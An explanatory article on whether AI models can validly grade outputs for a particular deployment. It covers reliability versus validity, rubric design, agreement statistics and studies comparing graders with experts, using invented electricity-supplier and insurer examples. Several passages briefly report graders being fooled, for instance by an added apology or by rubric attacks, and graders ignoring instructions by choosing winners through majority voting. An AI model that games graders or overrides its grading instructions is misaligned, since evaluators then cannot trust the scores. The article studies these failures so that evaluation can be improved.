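# Whether AI models can validly grade outputs for a specific deployment

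## What an AI grader is and what makes its grades valid

An AI grader is an AI model that scores, ranks, or passes or fails the outputs of an AI system. Research papers also call it an autograder, an autorater or an LLM judge, after the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. Organisations use graders to compare models, steer training, sort data and decide whether a system is good enough for a particular job, such as answering a company's customers or summarising a hospital's records. A capable model can still give poor grades for that job if it lacks information about what the job requires.

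### What a grader receives and returns

The grader receives the output to assess, usually with the request that prompted it, and instructions. The instructions may contain a rubric, a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted. Some organisations add a reference answer, a known good answer for comparison. The grader returns a score, a pass or fail, a ranking, or a choice between two outputs, often with a written explanation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) also includes panels of several models, and people working alongside a model, in its definition of graders.

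An ordinary grader sees only this packet. If the fact that decides the grade is in a database or an unattached file, the grader cannot look it up. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of graders that run their own checks, aims to address this limitation.

The usual formats come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). In pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. Either format can include a reference answer. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 15 for six systems to 190 for twenty. Single-answer grading scales better, but its scores can miss small differences and may shift when an organisation changes the grader model. A pairwise win is also weak evidence that a system is ready for release, since both answers may be unfit.

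Zheng and colleagues needed a way to evaluate chat assistants' answers to open-ended questions with no single correct answer. Older automatic measures mostly compared wording with a reference text, and human evaluation was slow and costly. The team wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to maths, called the set MT-Bench, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as grader, agreed with those people about as often as they agreed with one another, and grading by model spread quickly afterwards.

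Those voters said which answers to general questions they preferred, and the study combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict. That verdict measures general quality, which is whether an output looks clear, correct and helpful to a reader who does not know the deployment. Fitness for purpose is whether the output does what a particular deployment needs, for its users and under its rules.

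Suppose an electricity supplier strictly requires its customer assistant to begin its reply with the priority phone number whenever a customer mentions medical equipment at home. A customer writes that the power is out and that her father uses an oxygen concentrator. The assistant sends clear, courteous and accurate advice on checking the fuse box and reporting the fault, but leaves out the phone number. Someone who didn't know this rule would rate the reply highly, but the supplier cannot accept it.

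### Consistent and wrong

Reliability is the degree to which repeated grading of the same output gives the same score. Validity is the degree to which scores reflect what they are meant to measure, for a stated use. If the supplier's grader has no instruction about the phone line and is run five times on the reply above, it may well return five passes. Its grades for that reply would then be perfectly reliable, but all five would be wrong. Averaging several runs reduces the random errors that make a grader unreliable, because they differ from run to run, but it does not reduce the systematic errors that make a grader invalid.

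Real graders can also be reliable without being valid. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran graders repeatedly on the same pairs of answers and showed each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had a test-retest score of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. Yet it was repeating a position bias, since the share of wins it gave to one position was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of a grader unaffected by order.

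Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a grader that never changes its verdict to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They argue that a valid grader has to meet two conditions, and they measure each with small edits to the text:

- S, for stability: of the edits that leave the correct verdict alone, the share after which the grader's verdict also stays the same.
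- R, for responsiveness: of the edits that change the correct verdict, the share after which the grader's verdict changes too.

A grader that passes everything scores S = 1 and R = 0, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. Both graders are useless and average 0.5, which is why Chen and colleagues do not combine the two scores.

The graders in the study had to judge whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer, so no model graded its own work. Across seven graders and four subject areas, compared at a similar level of stability, the graders ignored harmless rewording almost every time (S = 0.945) but missed about two in three changes of substance (R = 0.319). They noticed more often when an edit stretched a claim to cover more cases than when it made the claim sound more certain. The edits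 were deliberately minimal and all concerned one kind of fault, so 0.319 doesn't predict how graders will perform on other work. But the supplier could run the same kind of test in an afternoon by deleting the phone line from correct replies and checking whether the grades fall.

### From a broad idea to a score

The supplier's problem began before any grading, when nobody wrote the rule into the instructions. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a framework from political science that makes such gaps easier to find. The framework separates four levels: a broad concept, a precise definition of it, a scoring procedure, and the scores.

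Their worked example is text that demeans social groups. The broad concept covers every group and every notion of what counts as demeaning, and people disagree about both. A precise definition specifies particular groups and patterns of language, such as equating people with animals or a disease, and how to combine the counts of those patterns into a total. The scoring procedure specifies who or what does the counting and under which guidelines. Applying this procedure to a sample of outputs produces the scores.

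The supplier's broad concept is a good reply, and its definition might be "accurate about outages, with the priority line first whenever a customer mentions medical equipment". The scoring procedure consists of the grader model, its prompt, the rubric, and the rule that turns several criteria into one pass or fail. Wallach and colleagues argue for keeping the definition separate from the procedure, partly so that people who know the work but not the technology can dispute what the grader should measure. A call-centre manager can correct the definition above more easily than she can correct a prompt and a scoring script.

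Researchers often go from a broad concept straight to a measurement procedure without first defining the concept precisely. Chehbouni and colleagues compared how fluency was measured in studies that tested graders on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5, with five summaries in front of them. Three later studies also said they were measuring fluency, but one kept the original definition and confused it with a term for a speech disorder, one wrote its own definition, and one gave none. Their scales ran from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, and one study also had the grader compare summaries in pairs.

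Using a stronger model does not fix a mistake at this stage. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that meant to count the falsehoods AI agents asserted. Its grader flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, even when an agent was reporting a teammate's error. Three capable models reproduced the fault when the researchers scored their labels in the original way. The miscounting was also correlated with the difference the study was testing, so it biased the comparison rather than just adding noise.

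### Evidence that scores mean what they should

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes seven kinds of evidence for validity and argues that validity is always a matter of degree. Four of these kinds are most relevant to graders.

A scoring procedure has content validity if it covers all of the defined concept and nothing else. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to assess defendants, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, distinguished between leaving out part of what a test should measure and including something irrelevant. A rubric without the phone-line rule makes the first error, while a grader makes the second if it scores outputs higher because they are polished or come from its own model family.

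Convergent validity is agreement with another measure of the same concept that has already earned trust. For graders this nearly always means agreement with human labels, which may not have earned that trust. Jacobs and Wallach warn that matching an unvalidated measure gives a false sense of security. Chen and colleagues built predictors that used only the surface form of answers, and these reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections used to test graders. On MT-Bench's human votes the figure was 67.4%. A grader can therefore reach a good part of its agreement with such labels without assessing the content of the answers.

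A grader has discriminant validity if its scores stay the same when something irrelevant changes. AI graders have sometimes failed this test. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work in which graders confused fluency with relevance, and other work in which adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a safety grader to call it harmless. The supplier would want to know whether a warmer tone alone raises the grade.

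Scores should also predict outcomes that the rubric does not mention, a property called predictive validity. Jacobs and Wallach describe American health-care programmes that chose patients for extra help by predicting their future costs. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not equally healthy, because unequal access to care meant that costs did not reflect needs. A supplier can similarly check whether replies that failed the grader lead to more complaints and repeat calls. This evidence is unusually hard to dispute, but it arrives only after some customers have received the replies.

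None of this evidence shows that a model is a valid grader in general. Messick held that validity belongs to the meaning of scores and to the actions people base on them, and that whether the meaning carries over to another setting must be tested each time. Chen and colleagues point out that rewriting a text in a more formal register leaves the correct verdict unchanged if the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence, but may reverse it if the criterion is tone. A grader that ignores register is therefore suited to the first criterion but not the second. They also mention a rival account on which validity is a causal claim, meaning that the quality in question must actually produce the score. Even on that account, the quality has to be specified first, and it depends on the deployment.

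In *LLJ Cards*, a set of documentation questions for people who use graders, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) observe that users tend to treat a grader as validated by earlier studies and ready to move between tasks. They point out that a summary that informs a medical decision and a summary of book reviews for an online forum need different criteria, and that errors in the two have very different consequences. A grader that does well on one public test may also do poorly on another. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, fifth of 21 graders on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, a test built around objectively correct answers.

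### Measuring agreement

Comparison with experts is still the evidence an organisation can collect soonest, and it comes with its own arithmetic. The agreement rate is the share of outputs on which two graders, human or AI, give the same verdict. Suppose an expert at the electricity supplier and an AI grader each mark the same 100 replies:

| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
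| Grader passes | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| Grader fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The grader and the expert agree on 75 + 5 = 80 replies, or 80%. A grader that passed every reply without reading it would agree with the expert just as often.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. With pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each party passes and fails replies,

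κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

By chance, the grader and the expert would both pass 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72 of replies and both fail 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, so pₑ = 0.74. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The grader that passes everything gets exactly 0. The low kappa here is consistent with the table, where the grader caught only 5 of the 20 replies the expert rejected.

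A known weakness of kappa is that it can be very low when nearly all the labels are the same, even if the expert and the grader almost always agree. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results for that reason. Suppose that out of 100 replies, the expert fails two and the grader fails a different two. They agree on 96% of the replies, but kappa is slightly below zero. That low value is accurate in a sense, since the grader caught neither bad reply, but two bad replies are far too few to judge the grader on. Publishing the four cells of the table alongside kappa or the agreement rate lets a reader see whether a low kappa rests on only a few bad replies.

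The natural standard for an AI grader's agreement with people is the expert agreement level, which is how often qualified people agree with one another on the same outputs. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 matched human votes 85% of the time and humans matched each other 81% of the time when ties were left out. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%. Random voting would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them, so a rough chance correction puts GPT-4 at 0.70 without ties and about 0.49 with them. The second value is close to the kappa of 0.48 that Norman and colleagues associate with 85% agreement on this benchmark. The 85% figure is high in large part because it leaves out comparisons that people or the grader found too close to call.

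A grader can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being better than they are. Suppose each expert gives the right verdict 90% of the time and they err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. A grader that is always right agrees with any one expert 90% of the time, but so does a grader that has only learned to predict the majority view, if the majority is nearly always right. The second grader repeats the majority's mistakes. Low agreement between experts may mean that the cases are hard, or that the criterion isn't defined well enough for two people to apply it the same way.

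### Whether adoption outran validation

In their 2025 paper, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that enthusiasm for AI graders is premature because people have adopted them faster than researchers have tested their validity and reliability. They trace this enthusiasm to four assumptions: that graders can stand in for human judgment, that they evaluate capably, that they scale, and that they save money. They argue that early studies relied almost entirely on agreement with human ratings, which researchers had often collected under vague or inconsistent instructions. Later work focused on whether graders are stable and much less on what they measure. The paper compares graders to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that researchers once praised as cheap and scalable, but whose data quality later declined.

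People use AI graders because human rating is slow and expensive. Norman and colleagues recorded list prices in April 2026 of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a grader can read 10,000 outputs of 2,000 tokens each for about $3 to $100. In studies they cite, a grader repeats its verdict more than 95% of the time when its randomness setting is zero, though the figure can drop to 70% at higher settings. Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) reports on a business agent in live use, where reviewers judged whether the agent had completed its task. The grader alone was right 75.6% of the time, human reviewers alone 67.9%, and the two together 82.1%. The grader missed more of the completed tasks, while the humans more often credited incomplete ones. The comparison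 is observational and has no error margins, but it is evidence against treating a single human reviewer as the safe default.

Chehbouni and colleagues concede that AI graders bring savings, and some of their technical criticisms are now out of date. They criticize graders for favoring long answers, but a year later Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias across 21 graders, at least under one style of pairwise prompt. Chehbouni and colleagues' central criticism applies to newer models too, because even a strong grader can't apply the supplier's phone-line rule if it has never received it.

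Teams that run AI systems also seem to hedge by combining automated grading with human judgment. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, found that they want automated evaluation at scale but still rely heavily on developers' intuition, user feedback and expert opinion. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams and found that 52% used AI graders and 74% used human checking. In its case studies, every team that used a grader also had people review outputs, typically those on which the grader reported low confidence and a random sample of the rest.

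## Turning a deployment's needs into criteria a grader can apply

The electricity supplier could fix its grader by adding one sentence to the instructions. Most deployments need more than that, and the people who know the rules often haven't written them down. In another invented case, an insurer's AI assistant drafts replies to customers' questions about their claims. A reply is fit to send if it cites the right clause of the customer's policy, promises no payment, and, if the case involves an injury, refers it to a member of staff.

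The insurer's first rubric has a single criterion, "the reply is helpful and accurate". A customer writes that a burst pipe has ruined her kitchen floor, and that she slipped on the wet tiles and hurt her wrist. The assistant tells her that her policy covers burst pipes, that she should photograph the damage, and that she can expect payment within two weeks. A grader could reasonably pass this reply even though it breaks all three of the insurer's rules, because everything in it may turn out to be true.

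A rubric that a grader could check against the text might look like this:

1. The reply cites the clause that governs the loss, from the version of the policy that the customer holds. A reply with no clause, or with a clause from another version, fails.
2. The reply does not state or imply that the insurer will pay, how much it will pay, or when. "You should be covered" fails, and "a claims handler will decide" passes.
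3. If the customer mentions an injury to anyone, the reply refers the case to a member of staff and gives no view on the injury. If nobody is hurt, this criterion does not apply.

A reply passes only if it meets every criterion that applies.

Someone with no training in insurance could apply most of this rubric, but it has gaps. It doesn't specify which clause governs a burst pipe. It doesn't define an injury, so the grader has to guess whether one has occurred when a customer writes that the flood has left her unable to sleep. The first two criteria can also conflict. If the clause on burst pipes begins "we will pay for", a reply that quotes it word for word looks like a promise of payment. An experienced claims handler would probably deal with all these cases without noticing that a rule was missing.

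### The cost of grading the wrong thing

Software provides unusually direct evidence of how often an incomplete standard lets through unacceptable work. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of AI-written code changes to three open-source projects. The grader was not an AI model but a test suite, a set of programs that run the changed code and check the results. Four active maintainers, who decide what enters these projects, reviewed 296 of the changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They would not have merged about half of the changes that passed the tests.

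Maintainers are not perfectly consistent either. When METR showed them human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68%, and the estimate of one half already allows for this. METR also had maintainers review a few changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 issues, and only one issue had a good change among them. The tests' mistakes were therefore nearly all in passing unfit work. Some of the unfit changes that passed broke other code or did not fix the problem, while others worked but fell short of the project's standards for code quality.

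Each model had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest was from late 2025, so the figure of one half may not hold for current models.

### What a shared rubric changes

Experts who work to the same standard may disagree about what it requires until they write it down. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied fixes that an AI system at Google had written for software bugs. Three of the researchers each wrote their own rubrics for five bugs and marked the same 52 fixes as valid or invalid. Their verdicts had a Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's measure to more than two raters, of 0.307. The three had interpreted the causes of the bugs differently, and they disagreed about whether a fix could include unnecessary changes.

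Much of the disagreement came from differences between the raters' rubrics. When the raters marked the fixes again with a colleague's rubric, they agreed with their own earlier verdicts at a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49. Two raters using the same rubric agreed with each other at 0.53 to 0.84. The three raters then wrote shared rubrics from a template. Each rubric included the cause of the bug, a list of requirements, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable fixes. Three new raters using these rubrics reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66.

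The team next tested an AI grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 115 fixes for 48 bugs. A model drafted the rubrics and experts edited them. The grader's agreement with the human consensus depended heavily on what it received:

| Material given to the grader | Kappa with human consensus |
|---|---|
| Model-written rubric, no template | 0.29 |
| Model-written rubric, following the template | 0.38 |
| A known good fix, no rubric | 0.39 |
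| Templated rubric after expert editing | 0.57 |

Experts changed 44 of the 50 draft rubrics, mostly by deleting parts of them. Many drafts included requirements that a correct fix didn't need to meet, and some allowed only the fix that Google's engineers had used. With the edited rubrics, the grader accepted 93% of the valid fixes, up from 66%.

The human raters had also used the edited rubrics to label the fixes, which favours the grader given those rubrics. The 0.57 is better evidence that the grader could follow a rubric than that the rubric described a good fix. The grader's passes were also much less reliable than its fails. The consensus rejected 35% of the fixes it passed and accepted only 6% of those it failed. An insurer with similar results could let the grader discard the drafts it fails, but would still need someone to read the ones it passes.

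Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain for grading health advice. They built RubricsTree, a set of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for an assistant that answers questions about users' health and sensor data. A physician-led panel developed the criteria from 4,000 real queries, and a model selects the ones that apply to each new query. The researchers compared the resulting grades with those of six other experts using the intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between numerical scores and equals 1 when they match perfectly. It was 0.291 for an earlier grader that worked from general principles and 0.876 for RubricsTree. Kappa on individual criteria rose from 0.431 to 0.787. RubricsTree differs from the earlier grader in its criteria, yes-or-no format and selection step, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

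*PReMISE* (2026), an audit of rubrics from several sources, found that high agreement between raters did not make a rubric hard to exploit. It also found that no rubric was best on all four qualities it measured. A round of repairs reduced the rate at which attacks fooled the grader from 46.4% to 36.0%, which is still high for an organisation that expects people to game its grader.

### Criteria that lack their values

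Experts' time is expensive, which is a reason to have a model write the rubrics. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for financial research, where a rubric has to contain figures that were correct on a given date. It compared rubrics generated by five existing methods with rubrics that experts had written for three sets of questions.

The existing methods named between 47% and 95% of the experts' criteria, but only between 13% and 46% when a match also had to include the value the expert required. For example, a generated rubric might require a company's debt ratio but omit the correct value, so a grader using it would pass any plausible number. Listing more criteria didn't make up for the missing values. On all three sets, one method, Qworld, named more of the experts' criteria than FinAutoRubric, yet its rankings of answers agreed least with the experts'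 rankings.

FinAutoRubric, the team's own system, supplied the right value for 41% to 81% of the criteria. Experts write general guidance once, on matters such as what evidence is acceptable and how to allocate points. For each question, one model researches every expected value, and a model from another family reopens the sources and recalculates the figures. Removing the reviews lowered the share of criteria with the right value from 61% to 42% on the one set where the team tested this. The process costs more than a single request to a model. In a blind comparison, each of three in-house analysts preferred FinAutoRubric's rubrics to the experts' own, though analysts from another firm would have been a stronger test.

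The insurer's first criterion has the same weakness. "Cites the clause that governs the loss" states what the reply must do but leaves out the value, which here is "clause 4.2, escape of water". The insurer can write the clause into a rubric for each type of claim or give the grader the policy as reference material. Lee and colleagues also argue that financial institutions need their own standards because their compliance rules, the evidence they permit and what they consider material all differ. Insurers' policies differ at least as much, so a public rubric for claims replies could supply the criteria but few of the values.

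### One whole rubric or separate criteria

The insurer can give the grader the whole rubric and ask for one verdict, or have it grade each criterion separately and combine the results. Two studies appear to support opposite choices.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, recommends grading with the whole rubric by default. It tested five models on student essays, biology answers, records of AI agents ordering DNA, and responses to harmful requests. It measured error as the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale. With GPT-4.1 as grader, the error on harmful requests was 0.098 with the whole rubric and 0.235 with the rubric split into weighted parts. On the essays, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.134 and 0.136. The report's main result, a fall in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares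 the whole-rubric method with weaker grader models, so it does not measure the effect of splitting the rubric.

In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues tested prompts for grading one-sentence reports on oil and gas drilling, which a model had generated from sensor data. Graders compared each sentence with a reference. One prompt simply asked for a score, while the others set out eight weighted criteria drawn from expert annotators, with half the weight on whether the main operation matched. Graders with 70 billion parameters or more agreed with the experts considerably better when the prompt included the criteria.

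The studies differ most in what they count as simple. RAND's whole rubric was already an expert scoring guide, with a description of each score or a list of required items, while the simple drilling prompt had no expert criteria. To produce RAND's separate criteria, the model o4-mini broke up the experts' guide, and an algorithm set the weights using 85 synthetic examples. The RAND team therefore found that rearranging expert knowledge usually doesn't help, and the drilling team found that adding it does, at least for large models. The two results are compatible, and both favour a rubric with content from experts over one that a model has restructured.

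The two studies' results also seem to conflict on small models. In the drilling study, small graders misapplied the weights and did worse with structure. In the RAND study, they seemed to do better with a different method, which asked a yes-or-no question about one item at a time. On biology answers, this method cut the error of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1 did slightly worse with it. A small model may be able to answer one plain question at a time but not apply eight weighted criteria at once. The RAND study did not include reasoning models, and newer graders may handle long rubrics better.

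In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) separately tested two choices, whether to split a rubric into criteria and whether to grade those criteria in one request or several. They measured agreement between human and model graders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters put outputs in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. On a test of how well models follow instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.536 with the whole rubric, 0.464 with each criterion in its own request, and 0.167 with all the separate criteria in one request. In that last format, the graders leaned heavily towards answering yes. On essays, splitting mostly helped when the original rubric was complex, but not consistently when it was simpler.

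Grading several criteria in one request can distort the verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a grader's verdict on one criterion shifts with the other criteria in the request, even for the same output. Huynh and colleagues also found that three graded examples and some context usually helped GPT-4o grade essays. Its agreement with people on word choice in one set rose from 0.452 to 0.554. The same additions lowered agreement on several criteria for Llama 3.1 70B, so an organisation can't assume that an edit that helps one grader will help another.

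Separate grades also need a rule for combining them. RubricsTree splits the weight equally at each level, so a criterion in a group of five under one of four headings counts for 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20 of the total. This is easy to audit, but an average lets good marks make up for a serious failure. If the insurer weighted its three criteria equally, a reply that cited the right clause and referred the injury but promised payment would score 67%. The insurer avoids this by rejecting any reply that fails a criterion, a rule that a few lines of ordinary code can apply. Benzine and colleagues also recommend doing the arithmetic outside the model.

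The insurer can sensibly start by grading each of its three criteria in a separate request and combining the verdicts in code. Neither this method nor grading against the whole rubric in one request is better in every case, so the insurer should compare the two on replies that its claims handlers have marked.

### When graders supply their own reading

When a rubric has a gap, a grader will usually return a verdict anyway. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, call one form of this silent value completion, in which a grader picks a winner without declaring the trade-off that the choice depends on. In their example, two answers explain how to get to a campus. Answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost, while answer B recommends one option and is short. If naming two options and mentioning the cost carry weights of 0.35 each, and recommending one option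 and being short carry 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. If the weights are swapped, B wins by the same margin, so a rubric that gives no weights supports neither verdict.

Pan and colleagues first told six open-weight models which answer had won each criterion, so the models didn't have to judge this themselves. The models were to choose a winner only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If the criteria conflicted, they had to reply that the result was undetermined. The models were right in every clear case, but they chose a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. Every choice that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped favored the answer that had won more criteria, although the instructions banned majority voting.

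Models with reasoning switched on made this error only twice in 9,720 judgments. But they can't supply a trade-off that nobody has written. When GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, compared real answers under rubrics with no stated trade-off, it did not state its assumption in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. A better grader is therefore likely to follow the insurer's pass rule, but it may still make up its own policy on clauses that begin "we will pay".

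Graders can also differ from experts over what a single criterion means. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that graders came closest to human raters when a criterion described something visible in the text. They did worse when the criterion's meaning seemed to depend on a convention, such as judging essays by English learners against other learners' essays. The graders may have read these criteria literally, but the data couldn't distinguish this from other explanations, such as a reluctance to award top marks.

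Experts may not share a grading convention. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from the Thai bar exam that reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the law. The marking regulation did not specify how much that omission should matter. One examiner gave the answer 1.0, and the other two gave it 7.0 and 8.0. Three AI graders credited the reasoning and took off a little for the missing section number. Their scores were closer to those of the two generous examiners, but nobody had decided that a small deduction was the right policy.

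Many of a grader's verdicts can depend on whose reading of the criteria it adopts. Pan and colleagues used a collection of human ratings to predict each person's overall preference from scores on individual criteria, in cases where one answer scored at least as well as the other on every criterion. The predictions were wrong 0.6% of the time when they used the person's own scores and 28.8% of the time when they used the average of other people's scores. How the criteria were weighted could not have caused the difference, because no weighting would have changed the winner.

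*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that forcing a verdict in such cases leaves the decision to the model, while the result looks as if it followed from the rubric. The insurer can reduce this risk by letting the grader answer "the rubric does not decide". A claims handler then rules on the case, and the insurer adds the ruling to the rubric. The grader may not notice that it has filled a gap in the rubric, so the insurer should also write test cases for known conflicts.

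### Criteria that change as experts read outputs

Even experts can't write every criterion in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners build checks for a model that picked out well-known people, companies and other names from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they discovered some of those criteria only by grading. The researchers call the resulting changes criteria drift.

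Practitioners added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also changed what existing criteria meant. Two people at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of them also admitted to failing outputs just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Drift can reveal that people mean different things by the same criterion. All nine practitioners wanted no hashtags in the output. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. GPT-4 wrote the same code check for both, which looked for the hashtag character and matched only the second person's grades. More grading could not have fixed this, because every version of the check that GPT-4 produced used the same interpretation.

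Early expert input still helped. In a separate experiment with product descriptions, Shankar and colleagues compared a fully automatic system with one that let a person choose the criteria. The automatic system produced nine checks that caught 49% of the bad descriptions, while the system with human-chosen criteria produced four that caught 73%. Both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems performed equally well, though the one with human-chosen criteria again used fewer checks.

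The user study was small, and each practitioner had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so some criteria might have settled with more time. The researchers doubt that they would settle completely, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. A new model or prompt produces different outputs, which can lead people to change their criteria again. One participant suggested that everyone read at least 20 outputs before choosing criteria, which would be a quick first step for the insurer's claims handlers.

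The insurer should treat the two kinds of change differently. If a handler notices that replies sometimes cite a clause the company has withdrawn, the insurer should add a criterion to the rubric. If handlers grow used to replies that hint at payment and start passing them, they have loosened the standard, and someone responsible for the rule should decide whether to allow that. After any change, the insurer needs to regrade its earlier examples under the new wording, since old and new grades no longer measure the same thing.

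## How well general-purpose graders match experts on specialised work

Once the insurer has a rubric, its cheapest option is to have a general-purpose model apply it, with no training on the insurer's own cases. Whether that model can stand in for a claims handler depends on how often the two agree, compared with how often claims handlers agree with each other. Researchers have measured both rates for several kinds of specialised work. For some kinds, models agree with experts nearly as often as experts agree with each other, within a few points, while for others the models do barely better than guessing.

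### Dietitians, psychologists and lay users

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. The researchers wrote 25 requests for advice in each field and had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, answer each one. The experts chose the better answer in each pair, and GPT-4, a common grader at the time, judged the same pairs.

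When prompted to act as an expert in the field, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64%. With a plain prompt, the figures were 64% and 60%. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and psychologists 72%. Guessing would give 50%, so in dietetics GPT-4 with the expert prompt was 18 points above chance, while the experts were 25 points above.

With only 25 pairs in a field, four percentage points amount to one pair, so the expert prompt may have changed very little. The study also included narrower questions, such as which answer was clearer or more accurate, with only about ten comparisons for each type. Agreement on those ranged from 40% to 80%, and the expert prompt lowered agreement with psychologists about clarity from 70% to 40%.

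The written explanations are more informative than the percentages. Experts rejected answers for faults that GPT-4 missed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it gave the reader a probable diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 tended to repeat details from the answers and often treated more detailed answers as clearer. The experts wanted plain language and no more information than a client could use, and one psychologist worried that a long list of symptoms would alarm an anxious reader.

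Szymanski and colleagues then asked ten lay users per field to judge the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both fields with the plain prompt, and 76% with the expert prompt. Closer agreement with lay users than with experts suggests that the grader was responding to general quality as it appears to someone who can't check the answer. Its scores would then help predict whether clients like the advice, but would be much weaker evidence that the advice is safe for them. An organisation that validated such a grader only against lay raters would find 80% agreement and could easily conclude that the grader was ready to use.

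The researchers suspect that GPT-4 leaned towards lay preferences because developers tune models mostly on lay people's ratings, but they didn't test this. Lay users would also be easier to match if they agreed with one another more than the experts did. The paper reports a statistically significant difference between the groups, but all the ratings in a field concern the same 25 pairs, so they are not fully independent. GPT-4 is also long out of date, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a current model would score.

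### Judging whole pieces of professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks took an experienced professional seven hours on average and ended in a piece of work such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Experts in each occupation compared unlabelled work by models and by professionals, and each comparison took over an hour. The team also built a grader on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons. They describe this grader as trained, so building it may have involved more than writing a prompt.

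Each verdict counts as 1 if it favours the model's work, 0 if it favours the professional's, and 0.5 if it is a tie. With H for the expert's verdict and A for the grader's,

agreement = average of 1 − |H − A|

When the grader's verdict is compared with an expert's, or two experts' verdicts with each other, the pair scores 1 if the verdicts are identical, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if only one is a tie. Agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

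A grader that declared a tie every time would score at least 50% on this formula, so the gap of about five points is more significant than it sounds. Experts scored 20.8 points above 50% and the grader scored 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as much. The average leaves out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was less likely to grade reliably, for instance because they required internet access or a programming language other than Python.

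Experts agreed most with each other, and with the grader, on work by weaker models, which is easier to tell from a professional's. A company choosing between two strong systems can therefore expect less agreement than the average suggests. The grader also agreed less with experts on work from OpenAI's own more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend expert comparison and do not regard the grader as a full substitute for it.

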